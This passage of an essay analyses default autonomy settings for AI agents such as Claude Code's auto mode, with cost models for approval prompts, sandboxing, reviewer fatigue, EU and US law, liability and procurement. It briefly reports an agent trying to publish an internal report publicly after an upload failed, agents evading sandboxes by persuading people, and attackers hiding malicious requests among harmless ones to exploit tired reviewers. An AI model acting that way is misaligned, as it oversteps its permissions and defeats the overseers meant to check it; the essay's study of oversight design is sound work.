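The most useful evidence would come from an experiment at launch. A vendor could randomly assign new users to start in manual approval or auto mode, then report each group's tokens per user, completed tasks, work that users had to undo, serious harm they had not asked for, and how many users switched modes. It would need to report flat-rate and metered customers separately, because extra use affects its profit differently for each.

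If metered customers in auto mode used many more tokens without finishing more work or suffering less harm, and the vendor launched the default anyway, revenue would be the most likely reason. If harm fell sharply and token use barely changed, safety would be a much better explanation. If completed work and token use rose together while harm stayed the same, the experiment could not show whether the reason was demand or revenue.

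Only a vendor could easily run such a test, because serious harm is rare and the test would therefore need many sessions. If such harm occurred in one manual session in 10,000 and auto mode halved the rate, the test would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Anthropic may already have some of the data. Between 14 August and 25 September, auto mode was the default on its flat-rate plans but not on most metered ones. It could compare how token use and harm changed in each group over those six weeks. The customers differ, so the comparison would be less reliable than a randomised experiment, but it would show whether use rose and whether harm fell when the default changed.

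These figures would show what a default does, but not why the vendor chose it. The best evidence of the vendor's reasons would be the criteria it set before its experiments and the versions it rejected afterwards. If a company had tested a default that reduced both harm and token use, its decision on whether to launch that default would be better evidence of its priorities than the changes it announced.

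## What would a responsible default look like?

A vendor's motive does not determine whether a default is responsible, because a vendor can choose a good default for commercial reasons or a bad one with good intentions. Judging the default requires a standard, and there are at least four plausible ones, which sometimes lead to different settings for the same agent.

### Four standards

Under an informed-choice standard, the default is whatever users would pick if they understood the options. Many developers would accept some risk to avoid interruptions, and this standard lets them. But users differ, and more than a fifth of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted the agent to ask every time. The same person can also want different things at different times. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage imagines a finance chief who clears 17 recommendations from AI agents after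 midnight. The executive is tired and wants an empty queue, but might have decided differently when setting the quarter's priorities, and it isn't obvious which choice a default should copy.

Under a protective standard, the default should limit harm to people who never change their settings, including those who don't know they can. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent unsure of its user's wishes should take the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, and should assume that users would rather keep their money. This favours caution, but not necessarily manual approval, which does little to protect someone who approves most of the dangerous commands they see.

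An agent can also hurt people who never chose to use it, such as customers whose records it leaks or colleagues whose work it overwrites. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, but auto mode blocked it. Users who accept this kind of risk do so partly on other people's behalf, so a standard meant to protect third parties would restrict some actions whatever the user prefers.

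The remaining option is to have no default and make every user choose before starting. Users then can't keep a default out of inertia, but they may use the choice to put off deciding. In Yan's experiment, one group had to set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every private-data action in the simulated day went beyond the assigned task, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They then let more overreach through than the people who had set no rules. Yan did not test a choice between permission modes, but the result is a reason not to assume that a forced choice protects users.

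The standards conflict even for one developer. Someone building a prototype with made-up data might reasonably choose bypass mode, because the worst likely outcome is losing an afternoon's work. If the next project connects to a live customer database, the customers have an interest in restrictions that the developer would rather do without. A protective default would give both projects the same cautious setting and slow down the prototype for little benefit. A forced choice would interrupt the developer at the start of each project and probably get a hasty answer.

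Whatever the law requires of vendors, the best compromise is to apply the standards to different decisions. Harm to third parties should determine a minimum level of oversight that a user can't remove with one click. Above that minimum, the default should protect people who never change it, since informed users can choose something else if switching is easy. Requiring users to choose makes sense only for questions they can answer at setup, such as how much an agent may spend.

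### When is a prompt worth the interruption?

An approval prompt prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the person refuses it. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, q the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and L the loss if it goes ahead. On average, the prompt then saves p × q × L. If an interruption costs c, the agent should ask when:

**p × q × L > c**

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that an interruption costs $1.50, or 90 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that users catch 13.6% of harmful actions when prompted, the rate in Anthropic's study of paid testers. A prompt then saves an average of $0.68 if the possible loss is $50,000 and $6.80 if it is $500,000, so the agent should ask only in the second case. The break-even point is a loss of about $110,000.

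The answer depends heavily on how good the reviewer is:

| Catch rate | Who achieved it | Ask if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reviewer (hypothetical) | $15,000 |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants, approving every action | $25,000 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | $88,000 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, overall | $110,000 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | $300,000 |

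Some published rules don't account for the reviewer's mistakes. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that an agent minimises expected cost by asking whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This is the same rule with q set to 1. With the inputs above, an agent following it would ask about the $50,000 action, because a perfect reviewer would save $5.

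*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the reviewer's reliability in a related problem, where a junior agent can hand a task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should hand over the task only if the senior's chance of success exceeds its own by more than the cost of asking divided by the loss from failure. If the junior is more reliable, it should keep the task however large that loss is. An approval prompt differs because the person judges the action instead of taking over the work, but mistaken refusals still add costs. If users wrongly refuse 1% of harmless actions and each refusal causes $20 of extra work, each prompt for a harmless action costs another 20 cents on average.

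Estimating p is harder than the arithmetic, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then decide whether to act on them or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of model-condition combinations. Some acted when they were right little more than half the time, while others usually escalated even at 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. These were small or older models making yes-or-no predictions rather than using tools, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents. A vendor should still measure how often each kind of action goes wrong instead of relying on the agent's confidence.

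Errors can also build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its low-stakes example, the expected harm from one action starts at a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model assumes that review prevents all the harm. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the cheapest policy in the same example is to review nothing.

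### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but asking less often may raise it. For a possible loss of $200,000, a prompt saves $3.40 at the testers' early catch rate of 17%, which is worth the interruption, but only $1 at their later rate of 5%. Each unnecessary prompt may therefore reduce the value of the necessary ones, and c does not include this effect.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then became steadily less reliable. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by burying one malicious request among 50 harmless ones. This worked 40% of the time against a system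 that referred most routine actions, and never against one that referred about a quarter of them.

Turan's simulation involved no people, and asking less helped in it because Turan assumed that prompts cause fatigue. Evidence from people is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18. Reducing prompts probably helps most when people would otherwise get dozens or hundreds a day.

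Automated review also changes the calculation, because a prompt then helps only with harmful actions that the reviewing model lets through. Across the 1,053 commands in Anthropic's study, people caught only six that auto mode missed. On those figures, adding a prompt behind the reviewer saves about $0.28 when the possible loss is $500,000. The loss would have to exceed $2.6 million to justify a $1.50 interruption.

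That is a strong argument against adding today's prompts to automated review, but a weaker one against asking people at all. Six catches is a very small number, and the study used commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted. People can contribute more when it is unclear what they want, as it was in most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined in March. Yan's participants, who faced that kind of question, also caught more than the testers did.

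Finally, the rule leaves out losses to third parties unless someone adds them. Suppose that a leaked database would cost the developer's company $50,000 and its customers another $450,000. Counting only the company's loss gives $0.68, so the agent does not ask, but adding the customers' losses raises the figure to $6.80, and the agent asks. A vendor that sets its threshold by what users will tolerate will leave out the customers' losses, because the customers never see the prompt.

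### Asking according to reversibility

Users can't estimate probabilities for every action, so designers look for simpler signs that an action could cause a large loss. The most common test is whether the user can undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking if an action is irreversible, if it exceeds a spending limit or if the agent's confidence is low. Reversibility and spending are the more reliable tests, because neither depends on the agent's confidence being accurate.

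*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) considers an action's impact as well as its reversibility. Its approval system first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Impact matters because many irreversible actions are trivial. An assistant that sends 40 routine emails a day would produce 40 prompts if it had to ask before every irreversible action.

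The main difficulty is sorting the actions. If the categories are broad, the system stops safe actions, and if they are very fine, somebody has to maintain a long list. A command may also be reversible in some situations but not in others. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless unless there are unsaved changes. Anthropic now gives its reviewing model the project's current status before such commands so that it can distinguish these cases.

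Reasonable reviewers may also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one considered 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. These opinions were simulated, but they suggest that users would dispute some of the judgements in a vendor's list of "high-risk" actions.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. Yan suggests a short countdown before an action takes effect, so the user can cancel it but doesn't have to approve it. An email assistant could hold each message for 30 seconds, and a deletion could move files to a folder that keeps them for a month. Unlike a countdown, the folder would also help users who weren't watching when the agent acted.

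### Reviewing plans and batches

A developer could approve one plan at the start or review the finished work at the end, instead of approving a hundred commands. Claude Code users reject plans more often than individual actions, which suggests that they give plans more thought.

A plan review can also be cheaper for the risk it covers. Suppose a task takes 100 tool calls, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and reading the plan takes ten minutes and costs $10. The chance that at least one call is harmful is about 1%. With a 13.6% catch rate, the review pays for itself if the possible loss exceeds about $7,400, compared with $110,000 for a prompt before a single call. But this assumes that the harmful step appears in the plan. Even a perfect reading would miss it if the agent decides halfway through the task to use a credential it has just found.

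Reviewing a finished batch avoids that problem, because the reviewer sees what the agent did. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their proposed code changes in the morning. This works well for unreleased code but is useless for a leaked password, because the harm has already happened. Shavit and colleagues therefore argue that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval first.

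Large batches can also lead people to approve items carelessly, as with Schrage's finance chief. A batch is more useful if it puts the unusual items first and leaves the routine ones in a log. The drawback is that the designer or another model then decides what counts as unusual.

### Sandboxing first

A sandbox reduces the possible loss (L in the rule) instead of relying on someone to notice the danger. An agent that can change only a copy of one project can't delete the company's database, so most of its actions no longer justify interrupting the user. Unlike a reviewer's attention, this protection also doesn't decline as the day goes on.

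Sandboxing takes work to set up and limits what an agent can do. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer whose tests need a private server will either have to take the time to grant access or turn the sandbox off. A vendor could reduce this work with ready-made settings for common kinds of project, but each extra permission weakens the protection.

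Some agents do most of their useful work outside any sandbox. A travel assistant has to reach the airline, and an email assistant has to reach other people. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent could get around a restriction by emailing someone and persuading them to take the forbidden action. They warned in 2023 that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents. A sandbox is therefore a good starting point for coding, but the agent still needs monitoring.

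### Separate settings and expiring permissions

A developer may trust an agent to run tests but not to send email, so one autonomy level for everything is often too crude. Separate settings let people give the agent more autonomy where mistakes do little harm and keep control elsewhere. Codex's automated review did not allow separate settings when Michael and Roesner tested it.

In Yan's study, participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required, because the categories were too broad. A ban on spending, for instance, also covers a taxi the user has asked for. Narrower rules would work better, and Yan proposes that the agent suggest them. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to allow messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients. People are more likely to understand such a rule than one that covers all email.

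Separate settings require software that can tell which rule applies. Yan built a model-based tool for this and simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. People who set rules in Yan's study saw about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but they did not reliably save time during the short session once the time spent on setup was included.

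Permissions also accumulate, and people forget what they have allowed. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents could stop periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. A vendor could apply this to individual permissions, so that access to a production system expires when the task ends and an allow rule expires after a month.

Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, despite some lapses.

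The main argument against expiry is that renewals add prompts. A developer with 20 allow rules that expire monthly would have to renew about one every working day, and would soon do it without reading them. Expiring only unused rules would avoid most of this work, but a broad and dangerous rule in daily use would never expire. It makes more sense to set the period by risk, with a year for a harmless test command and a day for anything that touches live data.

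### Friction in the right places

Most of the proposals so far reduce effort, but deliberate friction adds some before a decision that could cause serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build "strategic points of friction" into agents, along with displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They draw on research that distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow analysis. Routine approvals encourage habitual thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task.

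The friction could be a short wait before the "approve" button works, or a request to type the name of the database the agent is about to delete. Shavit and colleagues raise minimum review times as a possibility but leave open how well they would work. Schrage proposes a more demanding check, in which the agent finishes the work but does not release it until the user has revised the original instructions by changing an assumption, goal, limit or trade-off. This would apply only to consequential conflicts, such as when an executive tells an agent to flag price rises above 5% and later, at 11 pm, orders it to accept one.

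Adding friction is the least proven of the proposals, because none of these sources tests whether it helps people catch an agent's harmful actions. Typing a confirmation can also become automatic. If confirmations are rare, their direct cost is small, since 30 seconds of a user's time is worth 50 cents at $60 an hour. The greater danger is that a vendor adds friction everywhere and drives users to bypass mode.

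Raising and lowering an agent's autonomy level should take equal effort. The cookie and overdraft cases show how much a small difference in effort can matter, especially when the company benefits from one choice. If an approval prompt includes a button for switching to auto mode, a session in auto mode should sometimes offer an equally visible way back. For example, it could show how many actions the agent took without asking and let the user choose which kinds should require approval in future.

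Lowering the autonomy level should also restore the checks the user expects. According to Anthropic, auto mode suspends broad allow rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a developer once allowed every Python command and now switches from auto mode to Manual for more control, the agent will run Python with neither a prompt nor an automated review. Claude Code could avoid this by listing such rules when the user switches and asking whether to keep them.

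Making every setting equally easy to choose conflicts with adding deliberate friction to dangerous ones. Entering bypass mode should be harder than leaving it, because entering it by mistake is much worse than leaving it by mistake. Equal effort therefore suits the choice between manual approval and automated review, where informed people disagree. For more dangerous settings, the only firm requirement is that reducing autonomy is never harder than increasing it.

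### Why no existing design does everything

Michael and Roesner's survey shows how hard it is to combine these ideas. They reviewed 21 research designs that let users set permissions for agents, and none had all three of the qualities they looked for. Twelve designs required little effort from the user, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven expressed the rules formally, leaving little room for interpretation. Twelve enforced the rules predictably, without a language model deciding each time whether an action complied.

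Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. "Don't share my passport except with airlines" is easy to write, but software needs a list of what counts as an airline, and a model that supplies the list may get it wrong. A formal rule avoids the ambiguity, but the user may have to learn a special language to write it. Five of the low-effort designs also had predictable enforcement, and two had formal rules. Michael and Roesner believe a design can have all three qualities. They identify AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest so far, though PRUDENTIA falls short because it keeps asking the user for input.

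The survey covers a selection of designs, many of them not yet peer-reviewed, and one researcher did most of the classification. It also counts asking the user each time as predictable enforcement. That is a fair description of the software, which always follows the user's answer, but a tired user's answers are not very predictable. Even fewer designs would qualify under a stricter definition.

A vendor can avoid part of the problem by writing the formal rules itself. For example, a ban on sending passwords outside the organisation requires no effort from users, and the software can enforce at least the clearest cases without a model. Such rules can't reflect individual preferences, so they are suited to providing minimum protection for third parties. A reviewing model or the user has to handle other decisions.

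### A default for a coding agent

A responsible default for a coding agent could look like this:

| Action | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Read and edit project files, run tests | The agent goes ahead inside a sandbox, after saving a copy it can restore |
| Download a package, push to its own branch, use an outside service | A second model reviews the action |
| Change a live system, delete data without a backup, grant access rights | The second model reviews it, then a person decides |
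| Send secrets outside the organisation, turn off security logs, loosen its own permissions | The product blocks it, and the user has to do it personally |

For long tasks, the developer would approve a plan first, and someone would review the code before release. If nobody answered a prompt, the agent would skip that action and continue with work that didn't depend on it. The agent would lose access to live systems when the task ended. The developer could switch between automated review and manual approval with one key. Bypass mode would work only in an isolated environment and last for one session.

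This is fairly close to the default Anthropic already uses in Claude Code. The main differences are that the sandbox would be on from the start and a person would have to approve a short list of serious actions even if the reviewing model allowed them. The sandbox would make some projects harder to set up.

The human approvals are the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose one change to a live system in 500 is harmful and the possible loss is $50,000. If people catch as small a share of the harmful changes that the reviewing model misses as Anthropic's testers did, a prompt saves about 57 cents on average, less than the $1.50 it costs. If a better prompt let them catch 60% of those changes, it would save about $6.60. The prompt would therefore have to show which records the command affects, whether a backup exists and which part of the user's request it serves. A vendor should test such a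 prompt with planted dangerous actions, and stop requiring approval if people still approve nearly all of those actions.

### A default for email and purchases

An agent that handles email and shopping needs different settings:

| Action | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Read messages and calendar entries that the task needs | The agent goes ahead |
| Read bank records or unrelated private messages | It asks, unless the user has named them in the task |
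| Draft, label or archive | It goes ahead and offers an undo button |
| Reply to someone in an existing conversation | It waits 30 seconds so that the user can cancel |
| Write to a new recipient, send an attachment or post publicly | It asks and shows the recipient and the full text |
| Delete | It moves the item to a recovery folder for 30 days and can't empty the folder |
| Buy something | It asks, until the user sets a spending limit and approves the seller |

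The user would choose the spending limit during setup, since most people can say how much they are willing to lose. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A $50 limit would stop the purchase without any model having to work out what the user meant.

The ask-or-act rule supports a fairly low spending limit. At $60 an hour, the eight seconds that Yan's participants took per decision cost 13 cents. If one purchase in 50 is unwanted and users catch the same share of these as those participants did, a prompt is worthwhile for purchases above about $11. If the prompt interrupts other work and costs $1.50, the threshold rises to about $126. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and participants did not lose their own money. But the calculation suggests asking about small purchases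 together, when the user is already looking at the screen. If the vendor earns a commission, the prompt should state the commission beside the price.

These settings differ from the coding default mainly because the actions are harder to undo. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but no one can take back an email that a stranger has already read. A whole coding project can stay inside a sandbox, but messages and payments have to leave it to be useful, and they affect a recipient or seller immediately.

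The user is also better at reviewing these actions. A shell command may be unreadable even to the person who requested the work, but almost anyone can judge a prompt like "Buy a $25 lounge pass?" There may be only a dozen such decisions a day instead of hundreds, so asking takes less attention. A model can still filter out the easy cases, as the automated reviewer in Yan's experiment did, but only the traveller can say whether they want the lounge pass.

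An agent that both writes code and sends email should follow the stricter settings whenever it uses email, even if its user thinks of it mainly as a coding tool. The test results Anthropic published in August apply only to Claude Code, so they do not show how well auto mode judges messages or purchases in the company's other apps.

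## Who could hold vendors to a responsible default?

A vendor could adopt defaults like these voluntarily, but one that earns more from a looser setting may need outside pressure. No EU or US federal law prescribes a default autonomy level for coding agents. Some broader laws come close, and where they do not apply, liability claims, large customers and independent testers can pressure vendors.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

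Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act doesn't specify a method, so a provider could comply without approval prompts. Prompts that people approve by reflex might not be enough to comply.

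These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog.

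Even then, Article 14 is unlikely to cover a general coding agent. The European Commission explains that a system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, but not software development. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a system's intended purpose as critical, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A vendor that advertised its agent for ranking job applicants could therefore bring it under Article 14. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the marketing invited such uses.

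A customer can also turn a general agent into a high-risk system. According to Secure Privacy, a business that repurposes an agent for a use the Act lists as high-risk becomes its provider under the Act. A company that set up a coding agent to screen CVs would have to ensure effective oversight, even though the vendor had chosen its default autonomy level.

Manual approval would not take such a system outside the Act. Arthur Cox, another law firm, says that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

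The Act already requires employers who use coding agents to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems, which could include training on permission modes. But training alone may not make people read prompts, since developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who knew of incidents were no more careful.

### Rules on manipulative design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban applies only to online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), such as social networks and marketplaces, so it does not cover a coding agent.

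The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU law from 2005, prohibits any business that sells to consumers from using misleading or aggressive practices. It defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, so it could protect a hobbyist on a Claude Pro plan but not a developer using an employer's account. The directive concerns decisions about transactions, such as whether to buy or keep a product, so a vendor that hid the cost of longer runs would be easier to challenge than one whose default let an agent delete files.

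In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Against an unfairness claim, Anthropic could argue that users can leave auto mode by pressing two keys, and that in its tests the mode blocked many more dangerous commands than people did.

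Deception might be easier to prove. A label such as "Needs approval" could mislead users if the agent sometimes acts without asking, as Michael and Roesner found with an email draft. The FTC would also have to show that the difference mattered to users. An unwanted draft might not meet that test, but an unwanted payment probably would.

The FTC has won large settlements over interface design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The case concerned fees that people had not agreed to, so it gives little guidance on a permission mode that saves users time.

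### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It is not yet law, and when the Commission published it, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) cite a timetable under which all the rules would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

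Article 26 of the proposal comes closest to regulating default autonomy. It covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers, such as a shopping agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would have to choose an autonomy level when they first use the agent. They could confirm every contract, none, or only some, based on criteria they set, such as a maximum price, and could change their choice at any time. Dolejš's Czech trade-press article, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the business would have to send them a lasting record of their choice.

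A vendor could therefore no longer preset how much a shopping agent may buy without asking. But the proposal sets almost no minimum, because a consumer could choose to skip confirmation entirely. It also relies on a forced choice, which did not protect people well in Yan's experiment.

The proposal is stricter about conflicts of interest. If the vendor is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever autonomy level the consumer had chosen. In the earlier invented shopping-agent example, a vendor whose agent asked the consumer before payment would still make about $2.50 per order after computing costs, so this rule would probably bring back the confirmation prompt without ending the commissions.

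Article 26 would not apply when an agent deletes a file or pushes code, because neither action concludes a contract. It might apply if a hobbyist's coding agent rented a server. Financial services are excluded. Busch, a law professor, welcomes the new rules and notes that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates buying agents. Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment drew on Busch's research, so his approval is not entirely independent.

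Other parts of the proposal would cover more products. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative design to every business with an online interface, and a blacklist would prohibit ten specific practices. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision as one of the ten. Claude Code offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on its prompts for shell commands, even to users who deliberately chose Manual. A regulator might object to that when the user is a consumer, though Anthropic could reply that the option is a convenience and appears beside a plain "Yes".

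The proposal would also ban interface design that undermines compliance with its digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). For instance, a vendor could not make confirming purchases needlessly tedious so that people stopped confirming them. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread violations across the EU.

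The Commission was less willing to regulate defaults for features that keep people hooked, such as autoplay. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. It settled for an off switch, partly because it worried about disrupting business models. Agent vendors could make the same argument against a mandatory cautious default.

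### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose a developer never chooses a permission mode, and the agent deletes a company database under the vendor's default. The company initially bears the loss and can recover money from the vendor only if the contract or the law allows it. Software contracts usually limit such claims. For example, OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid over the previous twelve months.

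Vendors also warn customers about the risk. Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. A warning like this helps the vendor argue that the customer knew the risk, but a customer who never opened the settings may never have seen it.

If an agent harms a third party, that person will usually seek compensation from the business that used it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon for its users, Legal 500 reports that a US appeals court, on the evidence so far, treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems. That ruling concerned a preliminary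 injunction under an anti-hacking law, so it does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a stronger claim. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't exclude liability by contract. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects introduced by its own updates, which could include a new default.

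The directive would not help in the database example, however, because it allows only individuals to claim and excludes data used for professional purposes. It could cover a hobbyist whose agent destroyed years of family photos, but a court would still have to decide whether the default made the product less safe than people are entitled to expect. A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, but no such rule exists for agent defaults. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may leave people who run an agent such as OpenClaw with nobody to claim against.

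US law is less settled. Courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and they often reject product liability claims for purely financial loss. A business whose data an agent destroyed would then have to rely on its contract.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report with more than 100 contributors, find that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. That makes it hard to decide whom to hold responsible for many failures. A default setting is a simpler case, because one company chose it and could have chosen differently.

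### How liability would change the choice

The effect depends on how much of the loss the vendor bears. In the earlier example, removing prompts raised a developer's monthly bill from $84 to $144. At Anthropic's average serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the vendor keeps about $51 of the extra $60. If the looser default also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an $80,000 loss, the added loss averages $80 a month.

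| Vendor's share of the loss | Expected cost to the vendor | Gain from the looser default |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $51 |
| Up to twelve months' fees ($1,728) | $1.73 | About $49 |
| All of it | $80 | −$29 |

A vendor that bore the whole loss would either keep the prompts or improve its reviewer or sandbox until the added risk cost less than $51. If its liability were capped at a year's fees, it would have almost no reason to change anything.

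Liability doesn't necessarily favour manual approval. If automated review prevents more harm than approval prompts do, as Anthropic's tests suggest, vendors that had to pay for harm would have another reason to adopt automated review. Liability therefore has an advantage over a law that prescribes one permission mode, because vendors would have to reconsider their defaults whenever the evidence changed.

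A badly designed liability rule could make defaults worse. If clicking "yes" shifted the loss to the user, vendors would have an incentive to ask about everything, even if few people read the prompts. Courts could avoid this by asking whether a typical user could have recognised the danger from the prompt. Similarly, if vendors were liable only for defaults that users had never chosen, they could avoid liability by making everyone pick a mode during setup.

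If vendors were fully liable, they would raise prices or refuse risky work, and customers who expected compensation might make fewer backups. Sharing the loss would give both sides some reason to be careful. For example, the vendor could pay for harm that occurs under its own default, while a customer who turned on bypass mode for a live system would bear the resulting losses.

### What buyers can demand

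Large customers can press vendors for a responsible default without waiting for a court or a legislature. They provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so they have much more influence over the company than a hobbyist paying $20 a month.

Administrators can already enforce many of their own choices. In Claude Code, they can disable auto mode, change the starting mode, or keep auto mode and add ask rules that force a prompt for particular commands. Those prompts don't offer a switch to auto mode, because switching wouldn't remove them. Deny rules are stronger and apply even in bypass mode.

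If an administrator disables auto mode but leaves bypass mode available, developers who are tired of prompts may switch to bypass mode and lose all review. An administrator who wants manual approval should therefore disable both modes and check that people are reading the prompts.

Spending caps reduce a vendor's incentive to loosen its default. If the developer in the example had a hard limit of $100 a month, removing the prompts would earn the vendor an extra $16 instead of $60. A cap doesn't make any single action safer, though, because an agent can delete a database for a few cents.

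Most of these controls depend on an administrator noticing what the vendor has changed. A procurement contract could put more of that burden on the vendor by requiring it to:

- give 60 days' notice of any looser default, and keep the old one until the customer agrees to the change
- provide logs that show which actions a person approved, which a model approved and which ran unreviewed
- report how much token use and serious harm changed after a new default
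- pay for damage caused under a default that the customer had not accepted, up to an amount well above a year's fees

A government that buys agents could demand the same terms and publish them for smaller customers to copy. But buyers mainly protect themselves. A company has less reason to pay for stricter terms if it won't have to compensate the people whose data its agent leaks, so procurement works best where the law already makes the buyer liable to others.

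### Certificates, indexes and tests

Outsiders can put pressure on vendors only if they know how the products behave. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A government body, a nonprofit or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would run private tests before granting the certificate.

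The essay suggests finding an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it meets a chosen success rate, it is level 5, the most autonomous. Otherwise, the testers gradually add human involvement, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds. The result depends on the tasks as well as the agent's design, because the same agent might need no help with easy bugs and a lot with hard ones.

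A certificate would make products easier to compare, but it states a product's maximum autonomy level, which may not be its default. Claude Code offers several levels, and most people may only ever use the one it starts in, so the issuer would have to certify the default separately. A certificate also would not show whether human involvement prevents harm. The essay notes that an agent that needs a simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

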